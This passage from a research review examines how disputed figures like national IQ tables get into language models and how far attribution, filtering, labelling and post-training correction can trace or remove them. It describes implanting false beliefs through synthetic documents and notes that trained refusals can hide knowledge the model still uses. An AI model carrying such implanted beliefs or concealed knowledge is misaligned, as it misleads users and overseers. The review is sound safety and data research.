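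The retrieved passages make the result more believable. The model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may simply have associated the name with Ethiopia. In another case, the model gave English as the language of the word "Présent", and one of the top passages kept repeating the notice that an entry "is only available in English". Some passages were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

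In the part of the study most relevant to disputed figures, Chang and colleagues took 1,592 questions that the model got wrong and looked for the source of its answers. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers weren't really errors. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key listed him as a comedian, and he is both. Overall, only 7.1% of the top passages stated the wrong answer, and a much larger share matched just part of the question or answer. Most of the errors therefore look like guesses from loose associations rather than copies of a false page. A model could arrive at a low IQ figure for a poor country in the same way, and an investigator who looked only for pages with that figure would blame the wrong pages.

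As models grew and trained for longer, the pages that influenced an answer were more often pages that stated the fact. Today's largest models may rely more on such pages, but nobody has published a search of this kind for a model that large.

### Matching the words

A simpler tool searches the training text for the answer's exact wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times as much text as C4, in about four and a half seconds per answer.

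The search is fast because the team's index lists every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the computer can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The tool marks the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus, keeps those with the most unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each. If an answer says the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the user can open the pages with the same words and see where they came from.

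A match shows only that the model could have learned the words from that page, as with the phrase about electron microscopes. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. Unlike a retrieval system, the tool searches for them only after the model has finished writing.

Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. The new names broke the code into short fragments that many documents share, and on longer excerpts the true source usually no longer ranked first. Exact matching would similarly miss a web page that rounds 75.2 to 75.

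OLMoTrace may also have trouble matching decimals. It doesn't allow a match to run past a full stop, and its tokenizer seems to treat a decimal point as one. It would then split 45.07 in two, although the figure is recognisable only as a whole. Searching the underlying index for the whole number would avoid this. Such a search is the natural first step in tracing a disputed table, since it yields a list of suspect pages that other methods can test.

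### Copies, distractors and what the scores measure

To check an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know the source. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by finetuning a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts. One set of documents taught it made-up computer functions that always return the same value, and another taught arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. Since these facts appeared nowhere else, a perfect method would rank the documents that taught a fact above all others.

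When each function appeared in a single document, a widely used method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each function appeared in 50 documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC declined less, from 70% to 45%. The 50 documents correspond to the copies in the toy example, except that each was worded differently.

The team also added distractors, documents in the same format as the question but about a different function, which drove TRAK's success rate to almost zero. A table of national figures is full of such distractors because every row has the same form. Keyword search did well throughout, but its task was easy because the invented functions had unique names. A search for "Kenya" and "IQ" would also return pages that criticise the table.

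Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the scores. A document's score averages over all its words, although only a few of them, such as the value the function returns, carry the fact. The rest is noise that drowns them out. The usual training penalty makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

$$\nabla(-\ln p) = (1 - p)\, \nabla\!\left(-\ln \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

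The left side is the gradient that most methods use, and the factor $1-p$ shrinks it as the model becomes more certain. If a model assigns a figure a probability of 0.99, this factor is 0.01, and the words that matter most add almost nothing to the score. This affects numbers repeated on thousands of pages, because models predict them with confidence.

The team fixed this by using the gradient on the right, without the shrinking factor, and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per function and distractors, the share of the right documents that the simplest method found rose from 1% to 100%. The new gradient also helped on an older set of real facts, where the team deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Deleting the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual gradient and by 40% with the new one.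 However, the benchmark only has answers that fit in one token, and a figure such as 75.2 usually takes several.

Sindlinger and colleagues instead studied knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, unless the name was very common. For 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. This fits Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that models can often piece together a fact after the obvious pages are removed.

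In 261 cases, the model trained on all the data gave the fact correctly and the model trained without certain sentences did not, so the deleted sentences had made the difference. Influence functions should have ranked those sentences highest, but the deleted sentences made up at most 26% of the top ten, even when the team ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one. Of the sentences ranked highest by a method related to EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both.

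Most of these sentences are at least relevant, since a model that often reads "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris". But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team blames the step that scales all gradients to the same length, because it gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. A table row is also a short fragment without a verb, so the same step could exaggerate a table's importance if the software scores it row by row. The models were small, and the team trained each only once, so chance may have affected the exact percentages.

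The scores work better for identifying large groups. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues studied how small models learn 15 points of English grammar, such as the rule that makes "the adults noticed themselves" right and "the adults noticed herself" wrong. For each point, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model without them. For every point and in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after deleting a similar random group, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Deleting sentences chosen by keyword search reduced accuracy less than deleting the most influential ones.

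Influence scores contain causal information, but they are more reliable for a set of 60,000 sentences than for a single sentence. The method may also work better for grammar than for facts, because thousands of sentences can teach the same grammatical rule.

An influence function normally starts from one particular answer, and tends to return documents that resemble it on the surface. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) propose starting instead from a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a general trait. They finetuned models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, then deleted the examples that scored highest for "evil" and trained again. Their method reduced the trait more than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. A similar score might trace a model's general tendency to rate poor countries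 as less intelligent, which no single figure captures. A researcher would first have to show that the direction represented that tendency and not poverty in general.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that developers should use attribution to learn which general properties make documents useful, then apply those lessons when choosing data for later models. They report no experiments of their own, and say their position fails if the resulting rules do no better than cheaper ways of choosing data at the same total cost.

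A high attribution score suggests that a document contributed to a model's answer, but not that a readable explanation of why it did is correct. Even if deleting the document from the training data changes the answer, that doesn't prove the explanation. If a model's IQ estimates for Africa rose after a developer removed every page with Richard Lynn's IQ figures, the cause could be the figures or the other claims about Africa on those pages.

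Matlin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced a small model's toxic output by at most 10%. Deleting half the corpus reduced toxic output by a third but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary language. Penalising particular words in context during training reduced toxicity four- to tenfold. As in the tests on invented functions, much of the influence came from a few words in otherwise harmless documents.

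### What attribution could prove about a disputed table

No published study appears to have traced a model's answer to the national IQ tables or any other disputed table. Related work, such as *DataDignity* (2026), uses documents that researchers made up. *DataDignity* presents its rankings of likely sources as an aid for human reviewers and warns against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused the answer.

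Researchers could attempt this with an open model such as OLMo 2. They could search its corpus for the tables' distinctive decimals and collect every page that contains several. Influence scores could then help them find pages that a text search misses, such as an essay that rounds the figures. They could cancel out pages that merely discuss intelligence in Kenya by subtracting each page's score for a nearby invented number, such as 75.7, from its score for the table's 75.2.

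The decisive test would be to delete the whole group of pages and retrain, at least over part of the training, then compare the result with a model retrained without an equally large random group of similar pages. If the probability of 75.2 collapsed only in the first model, and did so in several repeated runs, that would show that the original model had learned the number from those pages, which ranking single pages can't do. Low scores for individual pages wouldn't rule out the table as the source either, because each page scores low when a figure has been copied many times.

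Dividing the responsibility among the copies would be harder. Lynn's book, a blog that reproduces its table and a site that copied the blog contain nearly the same text, so they change the model's weights in nearly the same way and get nearly the same scores. Someone would have to check dates and links to find out which came first, because the scores could not show it.

Pages that quote the figure to criticise it would also score highly, so anyone who used the list to decide what to delete could remove the best rebuttals. Even a perfect trace would not settle the argument about sampling in Africa, because where a model's number came from has no bearing on whether it is right.

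These methods also apply only to what a model has stored, not to figures that it looks up, and outsiders mostly can't use them on commercial models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an investigator could train a stand-in model and trace its answers instead. This worked fairly well when the stand-in had the same general design as the original, even at a different size, and failed when the design was unknown. But the investigator had the original's full training data in every test. Zhang and colleagues point out that the task hardly makes sense without the data, because there are no documents to score. European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary doesn't show whether a particular blog post was included. Only the companies have both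 the weights and the documents needed to run the test on their models.

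## Filtering and labelling sources before training

Attribution can identify a bad page only after a model has learned from it. Developers could also deal with such pages earlier, when choosing the training text. They already filter web text heavily, but mostly for spam, repetition and bad writing, and a disputed table may have none of these faults.

### What cleaning does to a disputed table

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, which its operators deliberately leave uncurated. Developers who use it often start by blocking whole websites. Blocking the site of *Mankind Quarterly* would not remove all of Lynn's figures, because they also appear on ordinary websites and in respectable journals. Elsevier's site carries both his papers and some by Wicherts and colleagues, so blocking it would remove the best criticism of his figures along with his papers.

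Next, simple rules filter text by its form. The C4 filter, for example, kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark. This rule removes most table rows but keeps a sentence such as "Kenya has an average IQ of 75.2."

Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical pages, has a larger effect. Of the 100 pages about the invented country of Veltria, 70 endorse the disputed figure of 84, 20 quote it to criticise it and 10 give 97. If 60 of the 70 endorsing pages are near copies of one another and the software keeps one, 11 endorsing pages remain, and their share of the total falls from 70% to 27%. All 20 critical pages remain because each has a different text. The share of pages containing the figure therefore falls less, from 90% to 76% (31 of 41). Deduplication also misses a blogger's original essay with the table pasted into it, because the page as a whole resembles no other.

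Developers then decide how much weight to give each source, often by repeating text they consider valuable. Including each journal article three times would give more weight to Wicherts and colleagues' reviews, but also to the many studies that correlated Lynn's figures with income or disease.

A keyword filter is probably the worst remedy, though it looks like the most direct. Deleting every page that contains both "Veltria" and "IQ" removes all 100 pages, including the 20 critical ones and the 10 with a different figure. The model can still infer a low number from Veltria's poverty or its neighbours, but it can't mention the dispute alongside that guess because it has learned nothing about it.

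### Why a polished paper passes

Quality classifiers score text by how closely it resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, books or peer-reviewed articles. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), a common method is to train a classifier to recognise text similar to the collection. Another is to train a small language model on the collection and score each new page by how well that model predicts it. An unsound paper in a good journal resembles other papers in good journals, so both methods should score it well.

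*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not correspond to factuality.

Some newer filters rate content more directly. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, a language model rated several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers trained a small program to imitate the ratings, applied it to the rest and kept pages that scored at least 3. But a high rating for educational value doesn't show that a page is accurate. The retracted study of parasites and national IQ looked educational because it had a clear question, a method and a list of references. Its weakness was in how someone else had chosen the samples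 behind its IQ data, which a rater who saw only the page could not have checked.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) provides a rough check on FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from news outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share of text with an educational score of at least 3 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. These outlets supply too little text to move the overall score much, so the comparison doesn't prove that the score fails to track accuracy. But a developer who monitored only the educational score would have missed the decline in text from these outlets.

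### Keeping knowledge out

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the model on questions about related but less dangerous material.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In the optional second stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the corpus. The team trained several models from scratch with different combinations of these stages. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

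In the last phase of training, which used more scientific text, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier as a second stage reduced this to 4.96%. Almost half of what the word list caught was harmless by the classifier's standard. A word list for national IQ would probably also catch many documents that criticise the estimates. Returning these to the corpus would be harder, because the classifier would have to separate opinions on the same subject, whereas the biology classifier had to separate one subject from another.

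The models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not clearly decline. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Knowing what to look for is the expensive part, but the team could reuse a collection of papers and test questions that had cost its makers over $200,000. Nobody has assembled the equivalent for disputed statistics, although a filter for a single table could start by searching for its decimal values.

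Filtering had no such effect on how well a model used information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions, each about the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model that had never trained on Lynn's tables would presumably repeat them just as readily from a web page in its prompt. It might even repeat them less critically if the same filter had also removed his critics' work, but the biology experiment doesn't test that.

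Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the last phase of training. A language model rewrote the papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another. Neither version was clearly better than filtering alone, and training on them often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that the rewritten papers taught the models enough vocabulary to help them guess, and that errors introduced one by one did not form a coherent false account. This explanation fits the results of Slocum and colleagues, who succeeded with documents that all described the same false world. The failure also suggests that a developer can't reliably displace a bad table by scattering invented alternatives through the corpus.

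### How much ignorance is useful

These results should apply best to false statistics that are exact and rare. If a filter removes every page that gives 45.07 for Sierra Leone, the model should never learn that number. The same goes for the claim that one person in 90,000 has bixonimania.

A model can give a low IQ estimate for Sierra Leone without having trained on the national IQ table, so a low estimate alone doesn't show that the table got past a filter. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar problem with their own test, where always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Someone testing a filter for national IQ data would likewise have to check whether the model reproduces the table's exact figures.

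Removing a topic from training data also works better for weapons than for contested statistics. Developers want a model to be unable to explain how to alter a virus. But a model trained without any mention of the national IQ tables can't tell a student who made them or why psychologists object to them, and may answer with a guess instead.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument against deletion in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%. They measured how toxic the models' output was, with and without attempts to correct it.

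One correction instructed the model to be respectful. Another, called steering, finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. These are the scores for models trained on clean text and on the mixture with 10% from 4chan, using two prompt sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Lower scores are better.

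| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity, clean | Real Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model worse, but after any of the corrections it was less toxic than the model trained on clean text. Li and colleagues explain this by how clearly the model represents toxicity. If toxic text is rare, the model's internal signal for toxicity overlaps with its signals for other things, so suppressing it also disturbs the others. More examples make the signal more distinct and easier to suppress.

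The strong steering result overstates the method's benefit, because strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's ordinary language more than the clean model's. Weak steering did slight and about equal damage to both, so it gives a fairer comparison, and the 4chan model still did better. The benefit of adding more 4chan data began to shrink above 10%. However, the models were small, and Li and colleagues tested only toxicity and related abuse.

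A developer can steer a model away from toxicity because thousands of different sentences share that quality, but not away from wrong numbers in general, because "84" looks the same in a sound table as in an unsound one. O'Brien and colleagues similarly speculate that bad examples help a model avoid bad tendencies, which it can pick up from almost anywhere, but that deleting documents works for precise knowledge that appears in only a few.

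By that reasoning, deletion suits the figures in Lynn's tables, but a model's tendency to rate poor countries as less intelligent needs a different remedy. Training on pages that argue for the ranking might even help a model recognise such arguments, as training on 4chan helped Li and colleagues' models recognise abuse. That is a guess, and testing it would require comparing two models that differed only in whether their training text included those pages.

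### Labels instead of deletion

A developer can also keep a page and attach information about it. Li and colleagues included a simple version among their comparisons, in which a sentence before each post stated whether it was toxic. Starting the prompt with the "non-toxic" label worked well on ToxiGen, where the score of 18.99 was less than half that of the uncorrected clean model. It barely helped on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the score was 30.09, compared with 31.15 for the clean model.

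Most research on labels has aimed instead to make training faster. Allen-Zhu and Li found that labelling useful documents with a fixed string helped a model learn from them when they were mixed with junk. They suggested in 2024 that domain names, such as wikipedia.org, would do the same in a real corpus.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled web pages by source. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

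*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu. Full web addresses helped most. When the test prompt included five worked examples, a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same. Labels for topic or educational quality brought no clear gain, and adding the quality score to the address cancelled the address's benefit.

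A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the earlier quality scores had been too coarse to help. The corpus contained only pages rated 3 or higher, and rounding left just three labels. When the team kept one decimal place, the quality score saved as much training as the address did. Detailed topic labels also helped, though somewhat less.

### Faster learning is not trust

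None of these experiments shows that a model learned which sources are reliable. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the label mainly serves to group pages from the same source. Grouping makes text easier to predict because a page from a joke site will probably contain jokes, and it helps equally with a site that is always wrong in the same way.

Suppose that 90 of the pages about Veltria come from sites that give 84, and 10 come from a journal that gives 97. With a label $s$ for the source, a model can learn both facts separately. When a user asks without naming a source, the model that best fits the corpus still averages over them:

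$$P(84) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(84 \mid s) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

If the prompt begins with the journal's address, the same model should answer 97. Labels therefore make both answers available, and the developer has to choose between them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags differ because earlier questions and answers had shown the model that one tag went with correct definitions.

Web addresses in the prompt affect a model's answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with 4chan's. Adding factquizmaster.com also improved results, although no such site exists. The model can't have learned that this site is accurate, so it must have responded to the name. A model might likewise treat Lynn's figures as more reliable if they appeared on a website with a scholarly name.

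The quality score has a similar limit because it measures educational value. A label of 4.6 on the retracted parasite study would be accurate but wouldn't show that the study was retracted. A label such as "retracted in 2024" or "national figures disputed" would add the missing information, but warnings inside documents mostly failed to stop models from learning false claims. None of these teams tested whether such labels work better when they appear throughout pretraining.

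### Who decides?

Every blocklist or label of this kind depends on somebody's judgement. The best-known public example is Perennial Sources, a list in which English Wikipedia editors rate sources they have repeatedly argued about, from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted".

Researchers have also used the list to assess Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's. "Generally reliable" sources made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's, while "generally unreliable" sources made up 5.4% and 2.9%. Grokipedia cited at least one blacklisted site in 5.5% of its articles, nine times Wikipedia's rate. Part of that last gap arises because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources.

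Using Wikipedia's own list to judge a rival is somewhat circular, and Triedman does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the foundation that runs Wikipedia. So the two researchers repeated the comparison with ratings that combine several outside assessments of news sites, and got much the same result. Grokipedia did better on academic sites, which made up 19 of its 100 most-cited sites, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

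A count of citations to bad sources can mislead because it includes sites cited only as evidence of what they published. Indicator, an online publication, quotes a sentence from Grokipedia's article on a conspiracy theory about the Clintons that cites the conspiracy site InfoWars, but the sentence names InfoWars as one of the outlets that spread the theory. Indicator has other reasons for concern. Grokipedia rewrote its more sensitive articles most heavily, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites further studies in which Grokipedia's use of unreliable sources was worst on political and controversial subjects.

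Grokipedia is a good test of what a source list can add when filtering training data. More than half of its articles are adapted from Wikipedia, and their content is about 90% similar to the originals. A quality classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia would probably pass nearly all of them. Distinguishing them from the originals would require information from outside the page, such as who produced it and how.

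The main argument for a central list of discredited and contested sources is that judging a source takes time and expertise, so it makes little sense for every developer to repeat the work in secret. If the list is public, people can also see and contest the reasons for each judgment. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) points out that Wikipedia's readers can follow disagreements through citations and edit histories, whereas in Grokipedia they are settled out of sight as the text is generated. Outsiders cannot see how a developer's private blocklist was decided either.

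The main argument against a shared list of sources is that every developer who uses it would repeat its mistakes. If one encyclopedia misjudges a newspaper, readers can go elsewhere, but if every developer filters with the same list, the newspaper disappears from every model's training data. Musk has called Wikipedia an extension of "legacy media propaganda", and people who agree with him would be unlikely to let its editors decide which sources AI developers use. Giving any single group that power is risky even if he is wrong about Wikipedia.

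Limited coverage is a more practical problem. Perennial Sources includes only 880 web domains, and the sources it rates as reliable, unreliable or blacklisted account for about 16% of Wikipedia's citations. It also rates whole sites, while the problems with national IQ data are in particular papers and tables. A good rating for Elsevier would apply to the papers it publishes by both Lynn and his critics.

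A list of documents would be more useful than a list of sites, and one already partly exists for retractions and official corrections. An authority has ruled on each of these cases, so the list's compilers can record the ruling without taking a side. For contested data, they could note that a dispute exists and link to both sides without judging between them. Lynn's defenders might object even to a note, but labelling the data would be much easier to justify than deleting it.

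### Which sites stay open to crawlers

Website owners also shape the corpus, because they can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, though the large AI companies mostly respect these requests.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied three large corpora. Within a year, sites that provided more than 5% of the text in C4 had barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the share was over 28%. News sites added restrictions fastest, and in the sample of major sources, the restricted share of news text rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

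Later surveys show that reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in September 2025 that 10.6% of the million most popular websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler. The figure was 55.4% among news outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Popularity did not fully explain the difference.

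Suppose that, of the pages about Veltria, the 20 critical ones are on highly rated news sites and the 70 endorsing ones are on sites with low ratings. At Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's rates, a crawler that obeys robots.txt files would collect about 9 of the critical pages and 67 of the endorsing ones. The ratio of endorsing to critical pages would rise from 3.5 to 1 among the published pages to more than 7 to 1 among those collected.

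Real corpora have probably shifted less than this. Some publishers that exclude most AI crawlers, including *The Washington Post*, have allowed OpenAI's under licensing agreements. Some sites also block crawlers regardless of what their robots.txt files state, and the difference between reputable and misinformation sites is less consistent here. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that about a quarter of each group blocked a visitor that identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Both surveys also rely on ratings from one organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, whose judgements are open to the same objections as Wikipedia's.

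In FineWeb, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't attribute this rise to blocking, and they also report much larger increases for a different pair of periods.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% and 3.82%, depending on the country, opted out of AI training. The owners often hadn't made this decision themselves; in the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from default settings of the companies that host or build the sites. The study took its lists of sites from Common Crawl, so it missed sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, but the opt-out rate in a random sample of all Slovak domains was still only 4.30%. Almost all the small sites where copies of a disputed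 table tend to accumulate are therefore available for training.

When a site blocks Common Crawl, the crawler stops collecting its new pages, but the pages it collected earlier stay in the archive. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 comes from sites that now block Common Crawl. A corpus could therefore include a newspaper's 2010 report on the study linking parasites to national IQ, but not the same newspaper's report on the study's 2024 retraction.

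Blocking may affect retrieval less than training. Of the million most popular sites, 10.6% block OpenAI's training crawler, while 6.5% block the crawler that fetches pages when a user asks a question. A chatbot could therefore sometimes look up a correction that its developer was not allowed to train on.

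## Correcting the model after pretraining

Filtering a corpus for retracted papers misses those retracted later. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, worked with 91 papers that were already in the Dolma corpus when journals retracted them after 2024. Pretraining a large model again is slow, so developers usually try to correct the finished model. Several of the available methods change the model's answers but alter its internals less than those answers suggest.

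### Training a model to qualify or decline

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving 84 as the average IQ of Veltria, the invented country. The usual method is to train it on example conversations in which a user asks for the average and the model replies that experts dispute the figure. This raises the probability of the new reply and lowers the probability of "84" straight after the question. The training doesn't test how the model uses the number elsewhere, so the weights that link Veltria to 84 may hardly change.

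*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this in very small models that report which attributes are present in an input. The researchers trained them to stop reporting one attribute, B, but keep reporting another, A. The two share a direction in the model's internal activity, so a linear edit that removes B's signal removes A's too. Training can instead leave the signal in place and reduce the output for B, partly by lowering that output's bias, a constant added to it. Restoring the bias can then make the model report B again. A language model has no single bias for Veltria, but training could similarly suppress its output about Veltria without removing the underlying signal.

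Asking for balance in the prompt may not change the wording of a model's answers much. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting web pages on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They measured how many of the claims in each answer were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. A claim that acknowledged both sides counted as supported by both, so lower scores are better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 51%, and the strongest instruction to be balanced lowered this only to 50%. For Qwen3 32B, the same instruction raised the score from 54% to 56%. Telling a model which of its claims were in conflict improved its truthfulness on another test.

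### A forecast that gives the number away

Suppose the training works, and the model now declines to state Veltria's average IQ. A user then asks it to forecast what share of Veltrian teenagers will reach the British average on a new reasoning test. If the model assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 and still relies on 84, its forecast is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{100 - 84}{15}\right) \approx 0.14,$$

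where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With an average of 97, the forecast would be 0.42. Anyone who knows the method can run it backwards from 14% and recover the 84. For most users this is worse than the bare figure, because they see no disputed statistic that they could question.

For a real country, a forecast of 14% wouldn't prove that the model had used the disputed figure, since school results might lead to the same answer. An experiment could avoid this problem by teaching one model that the fictional country Veltria averages 84 and an otherwise identical model that it averages 97, then training both to decline the direct question. If their forecasts still differed by about 28 percentage points, both would still be using numbers they no longer state. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

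### Three tests of how deeply a model holds a fact

Slocum and colleagues came close to testing such a correction in *Believe It or Not*. They compared three ways of giving a model false facts: a persuasive instruction in the prompt, a direct edit of the weights, and finetuning on synthetic documents. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

The researchers first tested whether the fact affected related answers. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature. The second test challenged the fact. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another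 model argue with it for four turns. The third test used truth probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

The prompted model used the false facts in its estimates, and standard probes classified those facts as true. But the model often abandoned them when challenged. The directly edited model did badly on estimates and challenges. The model finetuned on synthetic documents did well throughout, except on some of the most blatant falsehoods. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. A stricter probe could still distinguish most of the implanted facts from true ones, though not the most plausible ones. That probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, which often describe the fact as surprising.

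In a side experiment, the team kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how different they were from each other. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but did much worse on related tasks and estimates. A set of caveats about one question is as narrow as those paraphrases, so a model trained on them would probably give the caveat when asked for Veltria's average IQ but still use 84 in the forecast.

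A standing instruction to treat the figure as unreliable might affect forecasts more, since facts given in the prompt did affect the model's estimates. But the model might stop following the instruction once a user argued with it.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Direct editing treats part of the model as a lookup table. AlphaEdit, the method that Slocum and colleagues used, takes the model's internal activity at the last token of a subject as the key, then changes a weight matrix so that this key produces a new value. For example, an edit could change the model's answer for the capital of France from Paris to Rome.

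The method struggled with facts that needed more than a few words. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short but doesn't identify the amendment. Specifying that it concerned abortion in Kansas in 2022 changes the key, because the activity at the last token also depends on all the text before it. The edit then applies to the long phrase instead of the subject. Adding more rewordings of each fact didn't consistently help.

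An average IQ is a single number for one country, so it suits this method better than most of the facts in the study. An edit might well replace 84 with 97 in a direct answer. But the edit requires a new value, and researchers on national IQ don't agree on one. It would also leave in place anything else the model learned from the disputed tables, such as Veltria's rank among its neighbours.

### Training on corrective documents

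Finetuning on documents affects more of the model's answers and is cheap for a single fact. Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before the model began to answer in line with a false fact. Their main experiments used 40,000 documents per fact, which cost about $16 to $80 to write, depending on which model wrote them. The most important factors were whether the documents agreed with one another and supported the claim directly. Attributing them to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference.

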